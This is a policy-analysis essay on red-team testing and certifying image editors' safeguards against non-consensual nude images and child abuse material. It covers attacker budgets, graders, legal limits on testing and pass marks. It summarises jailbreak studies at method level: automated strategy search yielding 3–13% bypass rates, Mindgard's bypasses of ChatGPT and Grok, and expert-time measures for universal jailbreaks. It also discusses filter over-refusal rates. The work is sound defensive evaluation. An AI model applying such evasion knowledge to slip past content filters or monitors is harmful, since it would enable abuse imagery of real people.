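The columns are separate so that a low overall bypass rate can't mask a high rate for one type of content. If 2% of test attempts seek CSAM and half of those succeed, they add only one percentage point to the overall bypass rate. The CSAM limits are ten times stricter mainly because no adult's consent can make the output lawful, so a strict filter affects fewer legitimate users, though it will still block some parents who want to edit holiday photographs of their children.

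The rows need different units because a persistent user can try many times. At a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000, a user with 100 independent tries has a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one NCII picture. To stay within 1 in 20, the provider would have to stop that user after about 50 tries, and sooner if the user learns from refusals. The persistent row therefore tests account monitoring as well as the filters. A provider whose model runs on its customers' own computers could not meet that row's limit this way. The three user descriptions are also still rough, and testers would need an exact budget of time, tools and accounts for each.

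The expert row is the hardest to defend in law. It sets no limit on how often experts succeed, but the Act demands safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. An expert who only types clever requests has also modified nothing. A regulator could add a limit, but if no capable editor can meet it, it would in effect ban the whole category. Requiring detection and quick repair is more realistic, and an expert's trick moves into the casual row once it has been public for seven days. An expert who keeps a method secret and uses it sparingly might escape the requirements in both rows.

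## Designing a red-team test of safeguards

To find out whether the example service meets its requirement, a red team (a group of testers) must deliberately try to make it produce prohibited outputs. The team's findings are useful to a regulator only if a second team with the same instructions would get roughly the same result. The instructions must therefore specify how hard the testers try, which requests they send, what access they have and who judges the pictures. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recommends a similar order of work. Its five principles form a step-by-step plan that begins with a clear statement of what the safeguards must achieve.

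A small test is enough to expose some systems. As the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to ten of the most popular nudification sites (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). Eight removed items of her clothing, and six undressed her fully without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. The watchdog AI Forensics got a similar result on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where seven of nine leading image tools undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026).

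If a tester gets a generative AI tool to produce prohibited output even once, that is good evidence that the tool has no working safeguards. A refusal is much weaker evidence that safeguards work, because it shows only that the tool blocked one request. If a tool lets through 1 prohibited request in 1,000, a tester who sends ten will see all ten refused 99% of the time.

### Attacker budgets

The attacker budget is the skill, time, number of tries, tools and access that the red team has in a test. The budgets below define the requirement's casual, persistent and expert users precisely enough for two teams to apply them the same way. The numbers are illustrative.

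| User | Time | Tries and accounts | Tools and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 10 minutes | 5 tries, 1 account | Plain words, simple changes to the photograph, methods that have been public for seven days |
| Persistent | 1 week | 100 tries, up to 5 accounts | The same, plus rewording, edits in several steps, a translation program and a free chatbot |
| Expert | 80 hours within 2 weeks | 5,000 tries, up to 50 accounts | The same, plus automation, downloadable models to practise on and professional knowledge of image filters |

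A test that varied only the text would miss minor changes to an image, such as cropping or recolouring, which even a casual user may make. In its May description of the coming ban, Euronews (2026) listed such changes among the tricks that providers must guard against.

The casual budget produces a bypass rate, while the persistent budget produces the share of runs with at least one prohibited picture. Each run represents one user who starts with no knowledge of earlier runs, so testers must not share discoveries between runs. A run ends after a success or 100 tries.

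Recording the try on which each run succeeded also helps, because testers can then estimate the chance of at least one success after any number of requests. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) plots this chance as curves, using a harmless stand-in for the illegal material. A regulator can use such a curve to see whether suspending accounts after 20 tries instead of 50 would make much difference.

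### Which requests to send

Testers can't send every possible request, so they have to draw a sample. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a public collection of 6,432 risky requests for image generators, makes this easier by labelling each request with its category and subcategory and including a written reason why it is risky. For the example service, testers could sort requests by type of edit, language, style of wording and kind of photograph, and then draw from every group.

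The number of test requests to draw from each group depends on what the regulator wants to know. Drawing in proportion to real traffic gives the best estimate of total misuse, but it can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose 98% of prohibited requests are in widely spoken languages, where the filters miss 1 in 10,000, and 2% are in smaller languages, where they miss 1 in 200. The overall bypass rate is about 1 in 5,000, which meets the casual limit of 1 in 1,000. But requests in smaller languages succeed five times as often as the limit allows, and users of other languages can exploit this weakness with a translation program. Drawing equally from each group reveals the gap, and the testers can then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

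The choice of photographs also affects the results. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four image editors with 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 risk categories such as violence and sexual content. It combined every picture with the same nine instructions, so any difference in how an editor treated two pictures had to come from the pictures. One editor, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, refused 81.5% of the harmful instructions when they came with safe pictures from the risk categories, but only 68.5% when they came with 200 ordinary photographs.

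Someone making a fake nude of a classmate will usually start from an ordinary photograph, so a test that relies on suspicious-looking pictures may overstate how well a safeguard protects people. The harmful instructions in this study were general requests to add or emphasise unsafe content, and the gap could be larger or smaller for requests to undress someone.

Small differences in wording also had large effects. The same editor refused every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of the requests that used another, although an automated text filter had rated the two instructions as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that single words triggered the refusals. With only three harmful instructions, the choice of a single one can change the result considerably. A certification test would need hundreds of wordings from many writers.

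Providers can also train their filters on public test sets. A system might then refuse all 6,432 requests in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and still allow a new one with the same meaning. A regulator can keep its requests secret, but only until the first test, because the example service runs on the provider's own servers, where every request is logged. The testers therefore need new requests for each certification. They can also send a public set alongside the secret one. If the bypass rate is 1 in 10,000 on the public set and 1 in 500 on the secret set, the provider has probably trained on the public requests.

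### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, every system receives the same list of requests, so the results are easy to compare and another laboratory can repeat the test. In an adaptive test, the red team changes its next request in response to the last refusal, as a real attacker would, but the test is harder to repeat.

A fixed test can miss new ways around a safeguard. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers then produced a new image by another method (Capital FM, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*). A test that contained only the original method would have shown the problem as completely fixed. Mindgard also found that a simple prompt that had worked on ChatGPT produced sexual and violent images on Grok (Axios,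 *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026), so the fixed list should include methods found on competitors' systems.

#### The 3% to 13% figures

Press reports about the EU ban have quoted bypass rates of about 3% to 13% for leading image generators. The probable source is an adaptive test in *RISE*, by Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the company White Circle. They used one language model to devise general strategies for getting nude images and to write requests based on them. They produced 2,500 pictures on each generator while searching for strategies, then froze the five best and produced another 1,500 to measure how well these worked. An automated grader scored the pictures, and people then confirmed the violations.

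| Image generator | Success rate according to the automated grader | Success rate confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 24.44% | 13.33% |

These success rates are for strategies chosen as the best of many, which the researchers have withheld, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed. Each request produced three pictures and counted as a success if any of them was a violation. For DALL·E 3, the rate per picture could therefore be anywhere from 4.4% to 13.3%. The test looked for female nudity in pictures generated from text. A nude of an invented adult is not NCII, so the figures measure how often nudity filters failed, not how often the generators broke the EU ban.

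These results are still worrying for anyone who has to set a requirement. Suppose a persistent user of GPT-Image-2 obtained the five strategies and sent 33 requests, each with three pictures. If the requests succeeded independently of each other, this user would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success, whereas the requirement for the example service allows 1 in 20. The attack was also inexpensive. Yang and colleagues paid about four cents a picture to test one of Google's models, and at that price the 4,000 pictures would cost around $160.

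#### When the testers are too weak

Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran earlier attack methods. The reported success rates for some were about 30% on DALL·E 3, but they fell to nearly zero under the new grading, partly because the earlier graders were poor. Providers also tend to block methods after publication, and the researchers admit that they may not have reproduced every method at full strength. A red team that used only the older methods would have concluded that DALL·E 3 was almost impossible to bypass.

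Before certification, a regulator can check a red team's skill by having it attack a practice service in which an engineer has left ten known gaps. A team that finds only two is too weak for its failure to break the real service to mean much. Adaptive testing also becomes more repeatable if two teams work separately with the same budget and log every request. If one finds a bypass within two hours and the other finds none in 80, the regulator should use the shorter time, since real attackers can also be lucky or skilled.

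Anthropic's 2025 trials of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations with its chatbot Claude, show that the same kind of safeguard can perform differently against a fixed set of attacks and against people who adapt their attacks. On 10,000 computer-written attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to get past the classifiers on eight sets of questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people had completed all eight. These classifiers protect a text model, and published trials of image filters rarely report both how often the filters block legitimate requests and how well they withstand adaptive attacks.

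For the example service, the fixed list suits the limit for casual users, which requires a comparable number. The limits for persistent and expert users require adaptive testers, because the danger from these users comes mainly from their ability to learn from refusals.

### The system the testers attack

An image model on its own can behave very differently from the product that customers use. Yang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen image editor in two forms. The downloadable model, which they ran on their own computers, carried out all 5,940 requests. Alibaba's hosted version, based on the same model, blocked 61.9% of requests that involved an unsafe sexual picture. A test of the model alone would have missed this protection.

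Small changes to settings can also change a test's result. In one experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained an automated attacker against a generator with a lenient output filter, and 13% of the resulting pictures were violations. When they made the filter stricter and left the generator unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell to zero. OpenAI's GPT-Image models let business customers choose between a default moderation level and a much more permissive one. A certificate based on the default level would not cover a customer that had chosen the permissive one.

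The red team should test every way customers can reach the service, including the website, the phone app and the connection for other companies' software, under every safety setting customers can choose. It should record the version, settings and date of each run. It should also distinguish refusals from technical failures, so that a provider in a certification test gets no credit for safety when its server is overloaded. Yang and colleagues repeated requests that failed for technical reasons, but they counted some of the hosted Qwen editor's error messages as blocks, because some of its blocks appeared only as errors.

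#### What the testers are allowed to know

The red team has two weeks, while the public has years and far more people. Giving the testers more information than attackers get can partly make up for this. The provider can tell them which filter blocked each request and how close a picture came to the threshold, which may save them days of guessing. A method the testers find this way should count only if it also works from an ordinary account, since attackers see only what the service shows them.

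If the provider suspends testers as it would other users, they may run out of accounts before they have measured the filters. If it exempts them, the test doesn't cover account monitoring. The simplest solution is to run both kinds of test. The provider can exempt accounts used to test the casual limit, which concerns single attempts, but suspensions must work as usual in tests of the persistent and expert limits.

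The provider should not know which accounts belong to the red team during these runs. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a provider could similarly apply stricter filters to known testers. The regulator can open accounts under ordinary names and mix harmless requests with the prohibited ones. The mix also makes the accounts more like those of real users, who rarely request only prohibited images.

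### Graders and their errors

A test with tens of thousands of pictures needs a program to do at least part of the grading, but programs flag some lawful pictures and miss some prohibited ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several programs with human judgments of nudity. The results below are for pictures from DALL·E 3.

| Grader | Share of its flags that people confirmed | Share of violations that it found |
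|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL2, a general image-reading model | 35% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria | 67% | 70% |

Suppose the testers send the example service 10,000 casual requests and 10 of them yield prohibited pictures, exactly the permitted rate. A grader like NudeNet would find about one, making the service look ten times safer than it is. A grader like InternVL2 would find eight but would also flag at least 15 lawful pictures, so the service would seem to exceed the limit more than twofold. In practice it would probably flag many more lawful pictures, because violations would be much rarer in this test than in the pictures the researchers used to measure its accuracy.

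NudeNet probably scored low partly because any picture that reaches the grader has already passed the provider's output filter, and similar classifiers tend to miss the same pictures. The provider's own classifier should therefore never be the grader.

Lenient or careless grading can distort a whole line of research. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined one attack method that had a 100% success rate according to its own grading program and 0% according to their grader. The method had learned to produce harmless pictures that the program wrongly counted as successes. An adaptive red team that uses feedback from a weak grader can make the same mistake and waste its budget on pictures that break no rule.

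People therefore have to make the final decision, but they also disagree. On nudity, agreement between the White Circle annotators was 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, it was only 0.24 to 0.38. The annotators also belonged to the research team, which had an interest in finding successes, but they counted only explicit violations and left out borderline ones. Under the requirement for the example service, doubtful pictures count as failures, so the measured rates would have been higher.

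In a workable procedure, a program with a low threshold would select suspicious pictures, and three people would judge each one without knowing which system made it. A picture would count as a failure if at least two of them considered it prohibited or doubtful. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* instead used raters' confidence scores from 1 to 7, which take longer to collect but let a regulator change the cut-off later without regrading the pictures.

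The graders also need to check a random sample of the pictures that the program did not flag, to estimate how many violations it missed. The description of the White Circle method suggests that people reviewed only flagged pictures. If so, and if the program found 70% of violations, the true success rate on DALL·E 3 would be about 19% rather than 13%.

Better detection software can reduce the need for human review. OpenAI tested a new detector of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. The detector reduced the number of images needing human review by 48% while finding nearly as many abuse images, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Before using such a tool in a certification test, testers would need to know how many more abuse images it misses. Tests for CSAM also face strict legal limits on what anyone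 may generate or view.

### A matched set of legitimate requests

The test needs to include legitimate requests, because a service that refuses everything has a bypass rate of zero. The most informative legitimate requests differ from prohibited ones in only one respect. For example, testers might upload the same beach photograph twice, asking the service first to expose the person and then to change the swimsuit into a wetsuit. A good filter would block the first request and allow the second. If it blocks both, it is probably reacting to the photograph or to the mention of clothing.

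In Yang and colleagues' tests, the over-blocking rate varied considerably with the choice of harmless requests. On ordinary photographs, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused 3.6% of harmless edits and gpt-image-1-mini refused 0.7%. On safe pictures from the risk categories, the rates calculated from their published results were 10.9% and 7.0%. The researchers' headline figures of 14.0% and 11.5% are higher because they include requests to blur or obscure parts of unsafe pictures, and both systems refused about a fifth of those. These refusals could affect someone trying to hide their own body in a leaked photograph.

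The example service may refuse at most 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 50 requests close to the limit. Neither editor came close to meeting this requirement. With about 10 million legitimate requests a day, even the lower of their refusal rates, 0.7%, would mean some 70,000 wrongful refusals, compared with the 5,000 the requirement allows. The comparison is a little unfair, since half of the harmless instructions in the study asked for the removal of sensitive content, and the filters may have reacted to words like "harmful", which customers don't use when they want a stranger removed from a photograph. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a provider would struggle to meet both halves of the requirement.

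Testers should send the legitimate and prohibited requests during the same period, with the same settings. Otherwise a provider could tighten its filters for the bypass test and relax them for the over-blocking test. Testers should also check the pictures that the service returns. Yang and colleagues recorded whether each system accepted or refused a request, but they point out that an accepted request can still produce a harmless picture. A service can also respond to a legitimate request by returning the original photograph unchanged. This should count as a refusal, because the customer has not received the edit.

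### Three ways to state the result

The bypass rate is the simplest result to understand and, with a fixed list, the easiest to compare between systems. Its main weakness is that it treats every success alike, whether a picture appeared once by chance or was made with a method that will work for everybody.

#### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two language models released six months apart, one of which took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

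The times also varied greatly by subject. Davies gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A regulator can't assume that a company with strong protection in one area has it in another, so NCII and CSAM need separate measurements. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which Davies took as a sign that the gains came from engineering work on the safeguards.

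The expert time needed to break a safeguard is a suitable measure when the danger is that someone will post a working method, because it indicates how soon somebody is likely to find one. But it depends heavily on who the experts are, and a few people working for a few days give a rough estimate at best. Automation makes expert time even harder to interpret. The White Circle program did most of its searching without human help, so it used few expert hours even though it made thousands of attempts. A useful result would include the expert hours, the number of requests and the computing cost.

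#### Attack potential

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, combine several kinds of effort in one score. The 2017 edition of the evaluation manual awards points for what an attack needs:

- **Time:** 0 points for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, and as many as 19 for more than six months.
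- **Expertise:** 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the product:** 0 for public information, up to 11 for closely guarded secrets.
- **Opportunity:** 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate and 10 for difficult access. This depends partly on how many copies of the product the attacker uses up.
- **Equipment:** 0 for standard equipment, up to 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment.

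The evaluators look for the successful attack with the lowest score, so a single easy attack is enough to fail a product, however many others it withstands. If that lowest score is less than 10, the product doesn't qualify as resistant even to attackers with "basic" potential. If it is 25 or more, the product counts as resistant to those with "high" potential.

The scale fits online AI services badly. An expert who bypasses a chatbot with an ordinary computer and public information scores 6 points whether it takes 10 minutes or 7 hours, because both times are within a day. The 40-fold improvement that AISI measured would therefore not change the score. A regulator could borrow the list of factors but would need finer steps for time, such as ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week.

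The rules for smart cards score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, an approach that would transfer well to generative AI. For an image editor, repeating a posted method usually takes a layperson a few minutes and scores zero for effort.

#### One service, different verdicts

To pass, each of three versions of the example service must have a casual bypass rate of at most 1 in 1,000, withstand an expert for at least 40 hours before a general bypass, and score at least 10 points for that bypass. The score counts each account as one copy of the product.

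| Version | Casual bypass rate | Expert time to a general bypass | Attack-potential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 5,000: pass | 20 minutes: fail | 6: fail |
| B | 1 in 5,000: pass | 60 hours over 10 days: pass | 8: fail |
| C | 1 in 200: fail | 20 hours over 3 days, with 40 accounts: fail | 11: pass |

Version A has filters that stop nearly all ordinary requests but share one weakness that an expert soon finds. Version B has no such obvious weakness and fails on attack potential only because the Common Criteria are written for attackers who spend weeks or months. Version C has poor filters but strict account monitoring, so an attacker needs 40 accounts. This adds 4 points, enough for Version C to pass on attack potential, although it is the worst of the three at stopping casual misuse.

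With 10,000 prohibited requests a day, all from casual users, A and B would each produce about 2 prohibited pictures a day and C about 50. If somebody posts a general bypass for A, its total could rise to about 500 a day, as in the earlier example of copied wording. The same could happen to B, but probably later. A regulator would need to look at both the bypass rate and attack potential, because the bypass rate alone would not distinguish A from B, and attack potential alone would lead it to certify C.

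For these reasons, the casual limit should remain a bypass rate, while the expert result should be a time, with the accounts, requests and equipment listed beside it rather than combined into a total. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows how such times could inform decisions. In its example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, a hypothetical developer estimates the effort needed to evade the safeguards and then how much misuse this effort would deter. For an image service, the estimate would also have to account for how soon someone is likely to post the evasion method online.

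## Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testers who get a service to produce CSAM during red teaming may have committed a crime by making it. If they produce a fake nude of a real person who never agreed to take part in the test, they harm that person in the way a ban on such images is meant to prevent.

In the UK, it is illegal to create or possess CSAM by any method, even if the child does not exist. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, developers and charities therefore could not test models directly, and most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Individuals may also face legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) begins with a scenario in which police arrest a chief executive, a researcher or a start-up developer because of what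 users made with their models. Deliberately prompting a model to produce CSAM presumably carries more legal risk than releasing it.

Testing a service with weaker safeguards creates more illegal pictures. Suppose testers send the example service 30,000 casual requests for CSAM. It would return about three illegal pictures if its bypass rate were at the limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 300 if the rate were 1 in 100. Testers can reduce the harm by stopping after, say, ten pictures, which would take about 1,000 requests at the higher rate.

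Deleting the images after testing is only limited help. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that CSAM does harm as soon as someone creates it, while other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. The claim about other content seems too lenient for NCII, since in England and Wales it is an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

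### Authorised testers

A government can exempt selected testers from the criminal law, and the UK has begun to do so. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, let ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence can cover offences involving CSAM, fake intimate images of adults and extreme pornography.

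Before ministers can authorise anyone under the two sections, they must write regulations and get Parliament's approval. They can then authorise individual testers without going back to Parliament, as the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains. The regulations may set conditions and fees, allow ministers to suspend a tester, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI planned to help design the conditions, which should prevent leaks, limit the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. It expected the government to authorise only a few organisations. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers as possible testers, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

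Section 99 of the Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, but the testing defence does not cover that crime. A tester who retrains a model to see how easily its NCII safeguards can be removed might have to rely on a different defence and prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent. Ministers can extend the testing defence to this crime by adding it to the list of offences the defence covers.

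An authorised test gives the most direct evidence, since each successful attempt is a failure of the real service. But a few testers can try only a fraction of what the public will try, and outsiders can't inspect the pictures or repeat the test without their own authorisation. Published counts can also mislead. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* points out that a company may report more harmful outputs because it tested more or detected them better. A certifier should therefore publish failures per attempt, together with the attacker budget.

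#### The "without right" defence in the EU

The EU ban leaves testing to the "without right" defences in national law instead of setting up a scheme like the British one. A tester must therefore find out what each member state involved in a test allows, and there may be several. If the example service's servers are in Ireland and the red team is in Germany, an illegal picture exists in Ireland before the team receives it. The provider may need permission as well as the tester.

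A British authorisation provides a defence only to offences under UK law, and laws can differ widely between countries. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a legal divide between the United States and Britain over AI-made abuse images. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 to update the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. In early December, the new rules still needed formal adoption. Once the EU adopts them, member states will have to amend their criminal law, which would be a good time to add a clear testing defence.

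### Who should be allowed to test

Legal scholars in the United States have focused on protecting companies that want to test their models. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University said that the law should encourage major AI companies to make their models as safe as possible, and Stanford research recommended a federal "safe harbor" for red-teaming models for CSAM (Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). She later argued in a newspaper article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from testing.

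Child-protection organisations in Britain welcomed the authorised-tester scheme. Kerry Smith of the IWF said it could make products safer before launch, but Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said testing should be mandatory (Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*). Govender's point is important because a legal defence doesn't require testing by a company that would rather not know how its model behaves.

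Companies can also close independent researchers' accounts or sue them for breaking the terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes the legal protection that good-faith researchers would need. A company's promise not to suspend or sue researchers would not exempt them from criminal law.

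Developers need to test during development, because they can fix what they find. But they benefit from passing, so an outside body should run the certification test. A hotline that already handles abuse images would be a reasonable choice if it has or hires people who know how to attack image models.

### Consenting adults in NCII tests

NCII safeguards are easier to test lawfully because a red team can upload photographs of consenting adult volunteers and try to get the service to generate nude images of them. The example service holds no consent records for these volunteers, so its filters should treat their photographs like anyone else's.

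The results apply to other people only if the volunteers resemble them. If nearly all the volunteers are young and wear Western clothes, the test may miss that a filter works badly on older women or on people in religious dress. Actors and politicians are often targeted but are unlikely to volunteer, so the test also shows little about any special protection for famous people. Mantzarlis and Shultz avoided the need for volunteers by uploading an AI-generated picture of a woman. That works well for exposing a nudification site, but some generators put invisible watermarks in their pictures, and a service could treat marked uploads differently.

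Volunteers need to know who will see the pictures, how long the testers will keep them and how to withdraw. This conflicts with the need to hide test accounts from the provider, whose servers will also hold copies. The regulator can resolve most of the conflict by identifying the accounts when the test ends and ordering the provider to delete the files. The provider's staff might still see a picture during an ordinary abuse review, and volunteers should know this before they agree.

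### Testing the parts without making a picture

For CSAM, testers without an authorisation can disconnect the image generator and test only the safeguards that act before it. They send prohibited requests and measure the share that the prompt classifier would have let through. A blocked request cannot produce an image, so the bypass rate for those requests cannot exceed this share. If the classifier lets through at most 1 in 10,000, the service meets its casual CSAM limit for that set of requests, even if every later safeguard fails.

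The ceiling does not apply to requests outside the set, such as innocent-looking wording the testers didn't think of. It also cannot cover edits in several steps, where each request depends on the previous picture. Because the provider has to help disconnect the generator, it knows about the test and could tighten the classifier just for the test. Testers still need legal advice because even a request can be a crime, and the offences on the UK list include asking for a fake intimate image of an adult.

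An output classifier could be tested on existing abuse images, without making new ones. British police hold millions of abuse files in the Child Abuse Image Database, which the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes as a repository of all known CSAM from UK police investigations. If the law allowed it, a provider could send its classifier to the police, who would run it on a sample and return only the share it caught. This would measure how well the classifier recognises existing abuse images, but AI-generated ones may look different, especially those that have already got past a prompt classifier, so it could miss a much larger share of them. The files also show real victims, some of whom may object to their use in testing.

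### Proxy tests

A proxy test checks separately whether a model can produce each element that a prohibited image combines. The simplest version tests whether the model can generate realistic naked adults and whether it can generate realistic children. If it cannot generate naked bodies, it probably cannot produce most CSAM, though the legal definition may also cover sexual activity without visible nudity. If it can generate both, the test gives no assurance that it won't combine them.

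Proxy tests of filters can be more misleading. Suppose a different service allows nude pictures of adults and relies on two programs, a nudity detector and an age estimator, to block CSAM. In tests, the detector flags 99% of naked adults and the estimator recognises 98% of clothed children. The service blocks a picture only if both programs flag it, so we might expect it to block about 97% of CSAM. But the detector was trained mainly on adult bodies and the estimator on clothed people. If each recognises only 70% of actual CSAM, the service blocks about 49%, even though both programs passed their tests.

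The example service depends less on this kind of inference because it blocks nudity at any age unless it holds a consent record. Its nudity detector can still fail on children's bodies, but the service does not also have to estimate age correctly. A regulator that cannot order direct tests has good reason to prefer such designs, because it can learn more about them from lawful tests with adults.

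Using adults who look very young would bring the proxy closer to the prohibited picture and make the test more informative. But it might be illegal, because the 2011 directive also covers people who only appear to be children.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* uses a safer stand-in for the illegal images, a child wearing glasses. The researchers used current detection programs to remove as many pictures of children as they could from a model's training data, then tried to make the model generate the stand-in. They needed only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model. This is good evidence that such filtering is weak protection, because the test involved an actual combination of concepts. The test can't show how many attempts the illegal combination would take, because glasses may be easier or harder for a model to add than sexual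 content, and the researchers could not lawfully compare the two.

Authorised testers could make that comparison by running a proxy test and a direct test on, say, 20 systems and publishing only the verdicts. If 15 systems passed the proxy test and three of those failed the direct one, a pass on the proxy would have been wrong one time in five. Regulators in countries without authorised testers could then use the proxy with some idea of its error rate. This might be among the most valuable results of the British scheme.

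### Audits of training data

An auditor can also check a model's training images against lists of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* discusses a report by David Thiel that documented CSAM in a major training dataset. Companies that adopted the principles in *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024), from the child-safety organisation Thorn, undertook to safeguard their datasets against such material, and an auditor can check whether they have done so.

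A confirmed match proves that the dataset contained abuse material, but finding no matches is much weaker evidence that it contained none. British border officers scan phones the same way, and the UK Government states that the scan misses material not yet in the police database. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 abuse images and the auditor's list covers 600 of them. If the provider deletes those 600, the next scan will find nothing, even though 400 remain. AISI and Thorn list reliable detection of CSAM in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

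Even if the training data contains no CSAM, a model may still be able to make it by combining things it learned from lawful pictures. The auditor also has to know that the dataset is complete. If a company started from somebody else's model and never had the original pictures, the audit covers only the data the company added.

### What the certificate can say

A certifier should state which claims it tested directly and which it inferred. If the red team for the example service had volunteers but no authorisation to generate CSAM, the certificate might read as follows.

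Testers used photographs of 200 consenting adults to measure directly how often the service would make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) for casual users. It returned prohibited pictures in 2 of 10,000 attempts, which meets the limit of 1 in 1,000.

No test directly measured how often casual users could generate CSAM with the service. With the image generator disconnected, 12 of 40,000 prohibited requests passed the prompt classifier. In a separate test, the output classifier blocked 99.5% of intimate pictures of adults. An audit of the training data found no matches with the named list on the stated date. This evidence does not establish that the service meets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

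The 12 requests put a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 on the bypass rate for that set. The certifier should not multiply this by the 0.5% of pictures that the output classifier missed and report a bypass rate of about 1 in 670,000, because the 0.5% comes from pictures of adults and both classifiers may miss the same cases. The certifier should also not state that the service "cannot generate CSAM".

A regulator may reasonably want more than a finding of "does not establish". It can arrange an authorised test where the law permits one. It can also ask the provider to tighten the prompt classifier until no more than 4 of the 40,000 requests get through, which would bring the ceiling down to the limit without anyone making an illegal picture. The tighter classifier would probably also refuse more legitimate requests.

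## Setting a pass mark with help from toy and packaging tests

In the example certificate, 2 prohibited pictures in 10,000 attempts are enough to show that the service meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. A regulator needs a pass mark that justifies this conclusion, because a test covers only a sample of requests and a poor service can pass by chance. The closest precedents are US tests in which three- and four-year-olds try to open medicine bottles and operate cigarette lighters.

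### Child-resistant packaging

Since the 1970s, most medicines and many household chemicals sold in the United States have had to come in child-resistant packages. eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, part of the online edition of the federal rules, legally defines these as packages that are "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults. This definition is about as vague as "reliably prevent", and it allows for some children to succeed. It is usable because it comes with a test.

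Testers work with groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, in a place the children know, such as their nursery school. They seat the children in pairs, give each child a package and ask them to open it. The children may bang it on the floor, talk about it and watch each other. After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of any pair that has not finished, without explaining how. The tester also tells children who have not yet used their teeth that they may, and gives the pair five more minutes. To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80% for the full ten.

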